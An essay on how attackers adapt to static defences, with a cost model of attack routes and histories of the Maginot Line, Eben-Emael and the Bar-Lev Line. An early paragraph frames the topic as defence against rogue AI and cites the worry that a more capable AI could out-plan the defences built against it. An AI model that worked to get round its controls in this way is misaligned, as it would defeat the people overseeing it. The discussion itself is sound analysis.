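# Static fortifications and attackers who adapt, from the Maginot Line to rogue AI

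## What is a static defence, and how can an attacker adapt to it?

A static defence is one that its builders finish before an attack and leave in place, such as a city wall, a minefield, a bank vault or a computer network's firewall. It spares the owner trouble because it is there at all hours, whether or not anyone has raised the alarm. But an attacker can study it at leisure and plan around what he has seen. The proverbial example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its German border before the Second World War.

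People now also discuss static defences against *rogue AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not authorise and acts against their efforts to stop it. Some propose building defences in advance, because defenders may be too slow or too constrained to react once an attack has begun. For instance, Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, wants air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings before anyone releases an engineered disease. Critics answer that an attacker who can plan will strike where there are no such defences, and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that a more powerful AI would think of a strategy the defenders had missed.

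A *static defence* is a protective measure that the defender puts in place before an attack and cannot move or redesign during it. Bars on a ground-floor window are an example. The householder chooses which window to bar and how thick the bars should be, and cannot change either during a break-in.

A *prepositioned defence* is a static defence that the defender installs in advance so that nobody has to decide anything quickly when the attack comes. For example, many shops have a safe with a time lock. The manager cannot open it until the set hour, so a robber gains nothing by threatening her, and the defence does not depend on her courage or quick thinking. Many other static defences still need people to make decisions during the attack. A castle wall only delays attackers unless people on top of it decide where to shoot.

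An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence and chooses a target, route or method accordingly, like a burglar who sees bars on the windows and tries the kitchen door. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how card fraudsters adapted when British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals kept cloning British cards and used them to withdraw cash from foreign machines that lacked the new protection. They also made more use of card details in sales that didn't require the physical card. The banks had not foreseen how quickly the fraudsters would adapt.

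The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) lists terrorism and transnational crime under "adaptive risk", because the people behind them can change their behaviour in response to protective measures. Its example of a non-adaptive risk, reprinted in the IADC Lexicon, is the path of a tornado. The distinction affects how to value a defence. It is reasonable to value a storm shelter by comparing the damage with and without it, but the same comparison is misleading for a guarded building, because attackers would plan differently if the guards were not there. DHS warns its analysts about this problem.

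### Three ways to lose

An attacker can *bypass* a static defence by reaching the objective through a route it does not cover. The defence may still be intact when he gets there. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of people who worry about the length of the key in an e-mail encryption program. It compares lengthening the key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a low palisade all round would do more good. A spy who wants to read the mail doesn't need to break the cipher, because he can record the keystrokes the owner uses to unlock the mail.

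An attacker can also break the defence with a method its builders did not foresee. Cars with keyless entry open when the key is close by. Thieves found that they could hold a radio relay near a front door, pick up the signal from the key in the hall and pass it on to the car in the drive. This opened the car even though the key's code was as hard to forge as ever. The relay is a *countermeasure*, a method or device made to defeat a particular measure used by the other side.

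A static defence can also fail because a known method of attack improves. Bicycle thieves have always cut locks, and a lock that delays a thief with a hacksaw may be good enough for years. Once battery-powered grinders become cheap, the same lock is no longer good enough.

These are worth distinguishing because the defender is much more likely to see some coming than others. An open flank is often plain on the map, and the defender may have left it open on purpose. He can also see a known method improving if he keeps measuring the attacker's tools against his own margin. An unforeseen method gives no warning, so about the best he can do is have his own people attack the defence before the enemy does, and keep something in reserve.

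Researchers have documented how attackers choose among these responses in at least one field. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examines how Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in South-East Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA dealt with the technology that governments used against them. It sorts their responses into four types: the groups changed how they operated, changed their own technology, moved their attacks elsewhere, or attacked the defensive device itself. When Sri Lankan guards began to look for people who fitted the profile of a suicide bomber, the Tigers sent people who did not fit it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a fortress is "a limiting strategy", and they prefer a mixture of measures that the defender can adjust as attackers find the weak points. They also warn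 that a group which adapts successfully can become more dangerous than it was before. However, these groups were organised and had years to learn. Fences are partly meant to stop amateurs who give up at the first obstacle, and those people leave little trace in a study of this kind.

### The cheapest way in

A simple model shows why an expensive defence so often seems to do little to stop an attacker. Suppose a burglar can enter a warehouse through the door, the skylight or the back wall. He scores each route by the tools, time and risk of prison it involves, giving the door 10, the skylight 14 and the back wall 30. He picks the route with the lowest score, and attacks only if the goods are worth more to him than that score, measured on the same scale. At present, he comes through the door if he values the goods at more than 10.

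Now the owner fits a steel door, which adds 20 to that route. Getting through the door costs 30, and the cheapest way in is the skylight at 14. So the owner has added 20 and the burglar's cost has gone up by 4. In general, if *c₁* is the cost of the cheapest route, *c₂* the cost of the next cheapest and *d* what the defence adds to the cheapest, then

rise in the attacker's cost = min(*d*, *c₂* − *c₁*) = min(20, 14 − 10) = 4.

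Whether adding 4 to a burglar's costs is a poor return depends on the burglar. One for whom the goods are worth 12 would have come through the old door at a cost of 10 and made a profit of 2. With the steel door in place, his cheapest way in is the roof, which costs 14, so he stays at home. A burglar with a buyer who will pay 20 still climbs onto the roof, but his profit drops from 10 to 6. Most of the steel made no difference, because a door that added only 5 to the cost of entry would have had the same effect on both men.

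Schneier works through a similar case with a safe. His attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. The goal costs as much as the cheapest alternative, or the sum of the steps when an attack requires several. The cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore every attack that costs more.

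The warehouse owner could have spent the same 20 better. If he had put 12 into the door and 8 into the skylight, each route would have cost 22 and neither man would have come. A *choke point*, a step that many or all routes share, would be better still, because blocking it blocks all of those routes. If the goods can leave only by van through a single yard gate, spending 20 on the gate adds 20 to the cost of every route.

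| Where the owner adds 20 | Door | Skylight | Wall | Cheapest | Prize worth 12 | Prize worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | 14 | 30 | 10 | attacks by the door | attacks by the door |
| All on the door | 30 | 14 | 30 | 14 | stays away | attacks by the skylight |
| 12 on the door, 8 on the skylight | 22 | 22 | 30 | 22 | stays away | stays away |
| All on the shared gate | 30 | 34 | 50 | 30 | stays away | stays away |

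The table makes the owner's position look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that a unit of difficulty costs him the same wherever he adds it and that he knows every route and how difficult it is. If there is also a tunnel from the cellar next door at 11, and he has never heard of it, his steel door has made the easiest way in only 1 harder. In the model, an unforeseen method like this is a row missing from the owner's list, while an improvement in a known method lowers the number in an existing row. If a new cutting tool brings the steel door down from 30 to 13, the ambitious burglar goes back to the door.

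Böhme and Moore model a defender with uncertain knowledge over many rounds of attack. A firm has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible threats, and each successful attack costs it $25,000. The attacker knows what each threat would cost to carry out and picks the cheapest, if it is profitable. The firm has only estimates of these costs. When the estimates are exact, the firm blocks 11 threats and suffers no attacks. When they are poor, the best strategy depends on whether the firm can invest again later. If it can invest only once, it does best to block nothing, since it cannot tell which defences would matter, and the attacker strikes in every round. If it can add defences as attacks reveal the weak points, it starts by blocking 7 threats and suffers attacks in 15.7 per cent of rounds.

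This is the best argument I know of against static defence itself, rather than against static defence in the wrong place. But the firm in the model can absorb the losses from the attacks it learns from.

The defender loses $25,000, learns where the hole was and plugs it. If the first breach would ruin a defender, there are no later rounds in which to learn, so the quality of the first guess matters much more.

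An attacker also weighs his chance of success. If an alarm on the roof cuts the ambitious burglar's chance to 60 per cent, his prize of 20 is worth 12 to him on average, so the skylight is no longer worth the 14 it takes to use. DHS likewise counts fences and checkpoints as deterrents because they affect an adversary's confidence of success.

He may also leave the warehouse alone and rob the one next door. *Displacement* is the shift of attacks to other targets, places, times or methods after a defender has protected one. Security agencies call much the same thing threat shifting. *Threat Shifting*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a change in an actor's intent or targeting to avoid or overcome safeguards. The homeland security department's illustration, also in the IADC Lexicon, is a row of government buildings with barriers around only one of them. The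 barriers have worked for the owner of that building, but whether they have worked for the government that owns the row depends on what the attackers do next.

A defence's *residual value* is what it still achieves when the attacker avoids it. It may make the attack take more resources or time, give the defender warning, or free forces for use elsewhere. Sometimes a defence is meant to push the attacker onto a route the defender prefers, which is called *channelling*. For example, an owner who has a guard waiting on the roof may want burglars to choose the skylight.

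### Four questions for any case

The arithmetic suggests what to ask about a real fortress, missile silo or firewall, where nobody can read the costs off a table.

1. What did the attacker know? The burglar chooses by the costs he believes in. If he has not heard about the steel door, he plans for 10 and meets 30. RAND's advice to designers is to work out what information an adversary would need to get round a device, and how he might come by it.

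2. What alternatives did he have? The steel door gained so little because the skylight stood at 14. With a skylight at 28, the same door would have raised his cost by 18.

3. What did the diversion cost him? Money is only one measure, and an army may care more about weeks, trained men or the loss of surprise. The figure means little until one sets it beside what the defender paid. Where an attacker can counter a device cheaply, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the balance is in his favour however well the device works.

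4. Did the defender use the time gained? The warehouse model cannot answer this, since the owner makes his one move and goes to bed. But climbing onto a roof takes longer than forcing a door. An owner who hears the footsteps and telephones the police has got far more from his steel door than 4, and one who sleeps through them has not.

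## Did the Maginot Line fail?

France built the Maginot Line to keep a German army from invading across the common border before the French army could mobilize. The Germans made no serious attack on that border until 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell. By then France had lost the campaign further north, in Belgium and on the river Meuse, and people have argued ever since over how much the forts were to blame.

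### What the French built

Work began in 1929. In January 1930 parliament voted 2.9 billion francs for war minister André Maginot's programme, and the total soon rose to 3.442 billion, according to *André Maginot*, a page on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire. Lorraine got 55 per cent of this, Alsace 26 per cent and the Alps 10 per cent. The final cost was much higher. The National Interest's *The Maginot Line* gives estimates of 5 to 7 billion francs, and History Today's review, *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore*, puts it at around 6 billion, or roughly 7 billion euros in today's money.

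The strongest stretch ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to the Rhine at Lauterbourg. In *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025), the Cardiff University historian Kevin Passmore counts nineteen large artillery forts and thirty-two smaller infantry forts there, with concrete gun positions and shelters between them. A second law, in July 1934, paid for a few weaker works further north. Further south, the Rhine was the obstacle, and the French covered it only with machine-gun posts. They also built forts against Italy in the Alpine passes and on the coast.

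Hackenberg was the largest fort. It cost over 170 million francs, not counting its guns, and held about a thousand men. Electric trains carried supplies through tunnels as much as 96 metres below ground. Lifts and stairs connected the tunnels to seventeen fighting blocks above, some of which had guns with a range of twelve kilometres. The men could stay below for months, but the damp, the cold and the artificial light produced a state of mind they called *bétonite*, or "concretitis".

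An attacker would first have met guards in fortified houses at the frontier, who would raise the alarm and blow up the bridges. Outposts a few kilometres back would delay him while the fort crews took up their stations. Next were rows of upright rails set in concrete, which could stop a tank, and barbed wire and mines, all within range of machine guns and anti-tank guns. Behind them stood the forts, which could shell each other's roofs to clear off enemy infantry without hurting the crew underneath. The forts needed ordinary field troops with their own artillery to fight in the gaps between them, because a garrison that stayed underground could not stop an army from walking past.

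### What it was for, and why it stopped at Longuyon

The Line's most urgent purpose was to gain time. From 1928 French conscripts served for only a year, and the peacetime army could do little more than guard the frontier and train recruits. France needed two to three weeks to call up its reservists, and a surprise attack in those weeks might have taken Metz and the industries of Lorraine. The Germans had overrun much of France's northern industry in 1914, and the generals were determined not to lose an industrial region again. They could not gain time by retreating in Alsace and Lorraine, because the factories and mines lay close to the border.

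The French also needed a defence that used fewer men. Germany had about 70 million people to France's 40 million, and because few children were born during the First World War, the French army would run short of recruits in the mid-1930s. Fortifications would let a smaller force hold the north-east while the rest of the army went to Belgium.

French generals expected the main German attack to come through Belgium, as it had in 1914. In September 1920 they decided that the defence of northern France must begin with a rush into Belgium, and France and Belgium signed a military accord that month. This plan is the main reason the strong forts stopped at Longuyon. Forts along the Belgian border would have suggested to the Belgians that France meant to abandon them, and the French wanted the Belgian army's help and a battlefield outside France. The ground along the border was also unsuitable. Factory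 towns around Lille covered the land the army would have needed for trenches and wire, and the water table was too high for deep tunnels.

The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and narrow roads, lay between Belgium's open plains and the forts of Lorraine, with the river Meuse behind it. The French thought they could block the roads with felled trees and mines. They estimated a German army would take nine days to reach the river, which would leave plenty of time to send reinforcements.

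Belgium upset these arrangements in 1936 by declaring itself neutral, after which the French could no longer prepare positions there. They still planned to advance into Belgium. History Today reports that the government now publicly supported a continuous barrier along the frontiers, but Édouard Daladier, the prime minister, had begun to realise what it would cost, and the government did not provide enough money to build what it had promised. The defences the French added along the Belgian border were much lighter than the forts of Lorraine, and in Flanders they consisted of blockhouses and some planned flooding.

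Propaganda films told the French that the Maginot Line would protect their borders, though they also described it as only one element of the defence. Ministers sometimes went further and misleadingly assured an anxious public that nobody could break it. According to Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*, the page for Passmore's research project, people got their idea of the forts more from murder mysteries and science fiction than from official propaganda. The publicity had some military use, since a fort can only deter an enemy who knows about it. But it also encouraged the French to believe in a continuous barrier that the government was not paying for.

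### How the Germans planned their attack

Hitler wanted to attack in the west as soon as he had beaten Poland. On 9 October 1939 he sent his senior commanders a secret paper, *Memorandum and Directives for Conduct of the War in the West*. In it he called the front between Luxembourg and Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, "the only possible area of attack". That front began just north of the main French forts. He excluded the fortress of Liège and wanted the tanks to make "massed drives through identified weakly held positions".

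Hitler never mentioned the Maginot Line. The line is the most likely reason he thought a direct attack on the French border was impossible, but he also had good reasons for wanting the Low Countries. He feared that the British and French would move into Belgium and bring the Ruhr's factories within range of their guns and bombers, and he wanted Dutch and Belgian airfields from which to bomb Britain. He might well have attacked through the Low Countries even if Lorraine had had no forts.

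Germany's first aims were modest. An order from that October, in the Nuremberg trial transcript on the history site PHDN, was to defeat as much of the Allied armies and occupy as much of Holland, Belgium and northern France as possible. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, drew up a plan to push the Allies back through central Belgium to the river Somme. Hardly anyone liked it. Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of Army Group A on the southern part of the front, objected that it could not win a decisive victory. He proposed moving the main effort south, through the Ardennes and across the Meuse at Sedan, and cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. Heinz Guderian, a tank general, urged him to send the armour straight on to the Channel. Halder rejected the proposal, and in late January he had Manstein posted to eastern Germany.

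On 10 January 1940, a German aircraft carrying parts of the invasion plan crash-landed near Mechelen in Belgium, and the Belgians told the British and French what they had found. Historians dispute the claim that the Germans changed their plan because the enemy had read it. Manstein had been arguing for an attack through the Ardennes since October, and Halder's next revision moved only some of the attack's weight south.

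The decisive change to the German plan came in February. Officers from Manstein's old staff told Hitler's army adjutant about Manstein's rejected scheme. Hitler ordered a change on the 13th, and four days later Manstein explained his thinking to Hitler in Berlin. Halder issued new orders on 24 February. Army Group A would make the main attack through the Ardennes with seven of the ten tank divisions, while Army Group B attacked in the north to draw the Allies into Belgium and Army Group C, with nineteen divisions, faced the Maginot Line. Even then, Halder wanted the infantry to force the river crossings and the tanks to wait for more infantry before going on. In May, Guderian and other tank commanders disobeyed and drove for the coast.

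The line probably helped to keep the German attack out of Lorraine. It cannot explain why the Germans moved their main effort from central Belgium to Sedan, because the forts in Lorraine did not change between October 1939 and February 1940. Manstein's plan for the rest of the front depended on where the Allied field armies would be.

### Belgium and Sedan

General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, put those armies where the Germans wanted them. He planned to meet the invasion on the river Dyle in central Belgium, which would give him a shorter front than a line further back. Over the winter he added a rapid advance to Breda in the Netherlands and assigned it to the Seventh Army, which had been the most powerful part of his reserve. When the Germans attacked on 10 May, the best Allied troops went north.

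The defence of Sedan depended on two "series B" divisions, the 55th and 71st (Intersec, a security magazine, 2024). These were made up of older reservists with little recent training. The fortifications there were supposed only to delay the enemy until help came. According to *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, an unsigned Weapons and Warfare article, a member of parliament warned about the sector, but General Charles Huntziger, who commanded the army there, answered sarcastically and saw "no urgent measures to take".

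The Germans reached the Meuse in under three days and crossed it on 13 May at Sedan, Monthermé and Dinant. The French had no large reserve on the other side to stop them. The Germans reached the Channel a week later and cut off the armies in Belgium. Maxime Weygand, who replaced Gamelin during the battle, estimated that the French lost at least three-quarters of their most modern equipment.

If the Germans had kept to Halder's October plan, Gamelin's best troops would have met the main attack head on. According to History Today, that plan would not have been so immediately disastrous for the French. The forts and the French decision to advance would have been the same under either plan, so it is hard to treat the line as the cause of the defeat.

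### What happened when the Germans attacked the line

The first Maginot fort the Germans captured was La Ferté, a small work south-east of Sedan, at the western end of the line. The French had added it under the 1934 law, and Passmore calls it the weakest link of a weak sector. Its 106 men had only machine guns and anti-tank guns, and their quarters were too cramped. German engineers attacked on 15 May with heavy artillery in support. The ventilation failed, and almost the whole crew died, as Jonathan Beard recounts in StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Passmore's history. The fort had fallen by the 19th.

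On 14 June six German divisions from Army Group C attacked between Saint-Avold and Puttelange, where the French relied on flooded ground and light works more than on big forts. The French retreated after an intense bombardment and an infantry assault. The next day another German army crossed the Rhine, where the defences were thin, and then took Colmar and Strasbourg. Over the following days German infantry captured four small forts on either side of the first breach and broke through a weak section in the Vosges mountains. But the French stopped an attack near Wissembourg, in northern Alsace.

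By now the Germans had surrounded the line from behind. According to Passmore, the encirclement battle there was the second largest of the Second World War, after Kyiv in 1941. Most of the large forts were still holding out when the armistice took effect on 25 June. According to a book summarised by the French defence ministry's digital library, Bibliothèques numériques de défense (2012), the line's 22,000 men laid down their arms only when ordered to. The crew at Schoenenbourg in Alsace came out on 1 July, and plaques at the entrance now record that they had not been defeated.

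This is good evidence that the concrete was strong and the crews were capable. But the strongest forts never faced the main German force, with its tank divisions and most of its aircraft. By late June, the Germans also had little reason to risk lives attacking them.

In the Alps, the attackers had no easy way around the forts. Italy declared war on 10 June with some 300,000 troops on that front, and its assaults on the French forts failed. Dereymez (2014), in *La ligne Maginot des Alpes*, considers the fortifications a decisive element in halting the offensive. The terrain also helped, since an army could come through only a few passes, and the armistice ended the fighting after a couple of weeks. Still, the French held this front, which had received a tenth of the early funding, while the rest of the country was collapsing.

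### Folly or wasted success?

The oldest criticism of the line is that it wasted money. The encyclopedia entry *Maginot Line* calls it a "vain enterprise" and argues that tanks and aircraft would have been a better purchase. The argument is weak for tanks, because in May 1940 France had at least 3,300 and Germany had about 2,400. The Allies were badly short of aircraft, but France spent most of the fort money in the early 1930s, and aircraft bought then would have been obsolete by 1940, unlike concrete turrets. Passmore thinks the forts were not a disproportionate burden on spending.

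A better version of the charge is that the line tied up too many men. The Spectator Australia's *The greatest military folly of modern times* (2025) complains that the advance into Belgium left "the greater part of the French army" behind on the line. This is somewhat exaggerated. Passmore writes that nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on it at any given time, and that all the best divisions took their turn there. Even so, the French had built the line to save men, and in May 1940 they had about 36 divisions on and behind it, facing 19 German ones.

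Those who defend the line's record argue that it did its job and that the field army failed to use the advantage it gave them. It covered mobilisation in September 1939, as its builders had intended. It blocked the easiest routes to Paris, Alsace and Nice, and the Germans left its main works alone until they had won elsewhere. On this view, Gamelin lost the campaign by sending his reserve to Breda and leaving Sedan to two poor divisions. In The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, Jeremy Black thinks the French fought much better on the line than most people believe. He agrees with Passmore that the line was not in the wrong place and that the French did not consider it invulnerable.

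Much of the line's bad reputation comes from politics after the defeat. The Vichy government, which ruled under the Germans, never blamed the line, but supporters of Charles de Gaulle did, because he had argued for mobile forces before the war. They treated the forts as a symbol of a defeatist generation. Many later historians repeated some version of this "Maginot mentality", the claim that the French hid behind concrete because they no longer wanted to fight.

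Passmore rejects that explanation. Generals who wanted only to stay behind fortifications would not have sent their best armies into Belgium, and he traces the advance to a long quarrel over doctrine in which many officers had turned against defensiveness. Fortification was unpopular among officers, who regarded service in the forts as second-rate. But Passmore also finds that the line's weight in the army's structures "hamstrung" the Belgian operation. Black similarly reports that the line was overmanned and that a strong lobby within the army had an interest in fortification.

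I find this the most convincing of the three accounts, though the extra divisions might not have helped. If the French had only matched the Germans opposite the line, they would have had 17 divisions to spare. Some of these were fortress troops with little transport, who could not have marched into Belgium or held open country against tanks. The others would have saved Gamelin only if he had kept them behind the Meuse, and his orders give little sign that he would have. He already had a strong reserve that winter, and he assigned it to Breda.

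The Maginot Line protected mobilisation and Lorraine well, but it did badly at freeing troops for use elsewhere. The French could have corrected this in 1940 by withdrawing troops from the line, without changing the fortifications.

### Did the French mean to send the Germans through Belgium?

Some admirers of the line say the French built it to push the Germans into Belgium. *The Maginot Line*, on the website of the preserved gun position Casemate Rieffel, lists forcing the enemy to attack a neutral country among the line's aims. Such a plan would be an example of channelling, because the line would steer the Germans toward the French field army.

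That list is modern, but the idea is not pure hindsight. From 1920 the French high command treated Belgium as the most likely invasion route, partly because forts in the north-east would leave the Germans little alternative to attacking that way again, as they had in 1914. It planned to hold the forts with fewer troops and use the troops this freed to fight in Belgium.

The French may not have built the forts in order to send the Germans through Belgium. The commission that settled the line's course in 1926 and 1927 was mainly worried about a surprise attack on Metz and northern Alsace, and about the industry of Lorraine. More than half of the early money went to Lorraine, which suggests that protecting the province was the first concern. The Germans had also gone through Belgium in 1914, partly to avoid an older belt of French forts, so they probably didn't need the new forts to think of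 that route.

The French clearly neither wanted nor expected the Germans to come through the Ardennes. On 13 May the garrison of La Ferté heard gunfire from the direction of Sedan, half an hour away. According to Passmore, this was puzzling because the high command did not consider the area vulnerable.

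## How were Eben-Emael and the Bar-Lev Line overcome so quickly?

The Germans beat France largely by avoiding its strongest forts, but attackers have also attacked strong positions directly and broken through within hours. German glider troops did this in May 1940 at Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort, and the Egyptian army did it in October 1973 at the Bar-Lev Line, a chain of Israeli strongpoints along the Suez Canal. In both places, the defenders were counting on an attack taking long enough for them to bring up other troops.

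### Eben-Emael, May 1940

The Belgians turned a hill near the Dutch border into Fort Eben-Emael. Its guns covered three bridges over the Albert Canal, which runs through a deep cutting there. A German army coming through Maastricht needed those bridges intact to reach central Belgium quickly. The Belgians believed their forts around Liège had held up the Germans for ten days in 1914, and they wanted Eben-Emael to delay an invasion long enough for the French and British to march into Belgium and form a line.

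The Belgians expected the Germans to attack as they had in 1914, with very heavy artillery, and now with dive-bombers as well. Operation Ladbroke's *Eben-Emael*, an article on a battlefield-history site, describes the fort's roof as flat and as big as a huge sports arena, with no poles or wire to stop an aircraft from landing. Probably nobody had imagined a glider attack when the fort was designed.

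Two bunkers, each with several machine guns, faced inward to sweep the roof, the gun turrets could fire across it like giant shotguns, and neighbouring forts could shell it. The Germans therefore had to reach the guns before the crews used them. Gliders suited this because they arrive quietly and set down a whole squad in one place, while parachutists scatter. Hitler suggested using them. Germany also had the pilots. *Falling From Grace* (Mason, 2002), a US Marine Corps staff college thesis, explains that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, so the Nazis set up a large civilian gliding organisation to teach future pilots the basics. The roof was barely big enough to land on, and some of the pilots who flew there were pre-war gliding champions.

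The engineers in the gliders carried hollow charges, which no army had used before. An ordinary charge laid on a steel dome loses most of its force to the open air. A hollow charge has a cavity in the side facing the target. When it explodes, the blast from the cavity walls converges and drives a narrow jet forward at high speed, which hits with far more pressure than steel or concrete can resist. A couple of men could carry a charge that would pierce armour built to keep out artillery shells.

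The gliders landed on 10 May, before the German ambassador had told the Belgians that their countries were at war. The engineers blew up observation posts and guns, while troops from other gliders landed beside the three bridges and captured two before the Belgians could destroy them. The garrison greatly outnumbered the Germans on the roof, but it used almost none of its defences, or used them too late. Belgian and British airmen attacked the captured bridges two days later, but by then the Germans had surrounded the bridges with anti-aircraft guns, and they shot down many of the planes.

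It is hard to say how much of Eben-Emael's quick fall was due to the new methods. Operation Ladbroke partly blames Belgian mistakes at every level, and the landing could easily have failed if the crews of the two machine-gun bunkers had been ready. The fort's fall did not decide the campaign, since the attack through Belgium was partly bait, but a long delay at the canal would have left the Allies freer to turn back towards the Ardennes.

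Airborne attack was also more foreseeable than the Belgian plans suggest. At its summer exercises in 1935, the Soviet army dropped 1,000 parachutists and then flew in 5,000 more men while British and German observers watched. The French formed two parachute companies in 1936, but their general staff dismissed the experiment as "a circus act" and disbanded the companies before the war. Mason repeats a story that a Soviet air commander, touring the unfinished Maginot Line with Marshal Pétain in 1931, warned him that parachutists might make such forts superfluous, though the story may have been embellished over time.

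### The same troops on Crete

A year later, German airborne troops invaded Crete, and within ten days half of them were dead or wounded. The Germans took the island, but Hitler banned further parachute operations until 1943. He concluded that airborne troops depended on surprise and that the enemy now knew what to expect. The British did expect parachutists, after a summer in which fear of them had become a national obsession.

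Mason thinks Hitler drew the wrong lesson from Crete, and agrees with the airborne commander, Kurt Student, who later blamed his own tactics. Student had dropped his men in scattered groups, hoping they would spread and join up like drops of oil, and he had poor intelligence about the heavily defended island. His explanation fits the contrast with Eben-Emael rather well, since there the Germans had targeted particular guns and bridges that the defenders could not move, while on Crete they dropped onto an army without knowing enough about where it was.

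### The canal, the sand and the timetable

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in June 1967. In 1968 and 1969 it built the Bar-Lev Line along the eastern bank of the Suez Canal to keep the Egyptians from coming back. The line cost $235 million, according to the US Army historian Gawrych in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. The canal was about 200 metres wide, and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, called it "one of the best anti-tank ditches in the world". Engineers had piled up a steep sand rampart on the Israeli side. Gawrych gives its height as 20 to 25 metres, but the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) gives 12 to 15. Concrete strongpoints stood on the rampart every seven to ten kilometres, with firing positions for tanks in between. The Israelis had also laid pipes to spread burning oil on the water. Few of the pipes seem to have worked, but Egyptian frogmen still blocked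 the outlets with concrete the night before the attack.

Israeli planners expected the Egyptians to need at least 24 hours, perhaps 48, to get through the sand and set up a sizeable bridgehead. The head of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, had also promised 48 hours' warning of an attack. In those two days the air force would bomb the Egyptian anti-aircraft missiles and the reservists would join their units. The regular garrison of about 300 tanks and 18,000 men would hold the water's edge.

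Together, the two estimates implied that the Israelis would have three or four days between the first alarm and the arrival of a large Egyptian force with tanks. But the first tanks crossed the canal less than twenty hours after the alarm.

### How the Egyptians prepared

In the autumn of 1968, the Egyptian army began holding yearly exercises for a canal crossing. *The Crossing of the Suez Canal, October 6 1973* (Abouseada, 2000), a partisan account by an Egyptian brigadier, says that headquarters collected the "minutest details" of the line and considered the tides, the moon and the Israeli elections when choosing the date. The exercises also provided cover, because the troops who gathered near the canal in late September 1973 appeared to be there for the usual manoeuvres.

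The sand was the hardest engineering problem. The Egyptians had to move 1,500 cubic metres of it to open a gap wide enough for a tank. Sixty men with explosives and a bulldozer could do this in five or six hours when not under fire. At the end of 1971, a young officer suggested washing the sand away with petrol-driven water pumps. Five British pumps did the job in three hours. The engineers then bought stronger German pumps, and two of these with three British ones cut the time to two hours. In all, the army bought 150 German pumps and 300 British ones, more than enough for the seventy gaps it planned. The Egyptians used the pumps in training, but the Israelis apparently missed their significance.

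Even with the pumps, the infantry would be on the far bank for hours before their own tanks could join them, and the Egyptians thought the first Israeli tanks might arrive within fifteen to thirty minutes. The leading troops therefore carried large numbers of anti-tank weapons, including the Sagger, a Soviet missile that a soldier steered by wire to a target up to a mile away. The Egyptians had also built earth mounds on their own bank, from which tanks and missile crews could fire across the canal. Anti-aircraft missiles west of the canal could protect the troops from the Israeli air force up to about twenty kilometres into Sinai, and the Egyptians planned to stop after twelve to fifteen. That was enough for President Anwar Sadat, who wanted a limited success that would force Israel and the United States to negotiate.

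### 6 and 7 October 1973

Shortly after 4:30 a.m. on 6 October, Ze'ira told Israel's leaders that Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m. that day. It was Yom Kippur, the most solemn day of the Jewish year, and the army had not called up its reserves. Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, ordered his tank crews to wait until 4 p.m. before moving into their final positions, but the Egyptians attacked at 2:05 p.m.

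Some 2,000 guns opened fire, and at twenty past two the first 8,000 men set off in rubber boats. They climbed the rampart, went past the strongpoints and lay in wait for the Israeli tanks about a kilometre inland. Behind them, the engineers in wooden boats turned their hoses on the sand. Many of the gaps were open within two to three hours, and HistoryNet puts the total at "some 70". In places the water left mud a metre deep, and the engineers had to lay wood, stone and steel before anything heavy could pass. Clay in the southern sector resisted the jets. The Second Army, in the north, finished its bridges and ferries within nine hours, but the Third Army needed more than sixteen.

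The first tanks crossed around midnight. By dawn the Egyptians had about 50,000 men and 400 tanks on the eastern bank.

| | What the Israelis had planned on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | about 48 hours | nine and a half hours, with the wrong time of attack |
| Time to breach the sand and establish a bridgehead | 24 to 48 hours | many gaps in 2 to 3 hours, bridges and ferries in 9 to more than 16 |
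| Infantry in the strongpoints | about 800 | 460 |
| Forward tanks | on the rampart before the boats came | still waiting to deploy |
| Air force | free to bomb the missiles first | supporting the ground troops from the start |

By dawn on the 7th, 280 Egyptian soldiers had been killed. Their own army's studies had forecast 17,000 casualties in the crossing, and Soviet calculations went as high as 35,000 over the first four days. Those forecasts include the wounded, but even if the Egyptians had five men wounded for every one killed, their total casualties that night were only about a tenth of the lower forecast.

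### Which of the Egyptian measures mattered most?

The pumps saved three or four hours on each gap compared with explosives. The infantry did not need the gaps, and the tanks had to wait for bridges anyway. The pumps were more valuable because engineers could use them under fire, whereas the Egyptians thought a bulldozer would be nearly impossible to operate on the far bank in the first hours. Without the pumps, the infantry might have had to hold out alone well into the next day.

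They would have had a fair chance, judging by what happened to the Israeli armour. By late morning on the 7th the garrison's division had about 100 of its 291 tanks left, according to Gawrych. The CIA gives a milder figure, with roughly half out of action within 36 hours. It also found that enemy tanks had hit at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed, but that figure covers the whole war and includes the Syrian front. For the first ten hours in Sinai, the only Egyptian tanks in action against the garrison were those firing from across the canal and a few light amphibious ones further south. The infantry's missiles and other weapons therefore probably caused a much larger share of the damage on that first day than in the war as a whole.

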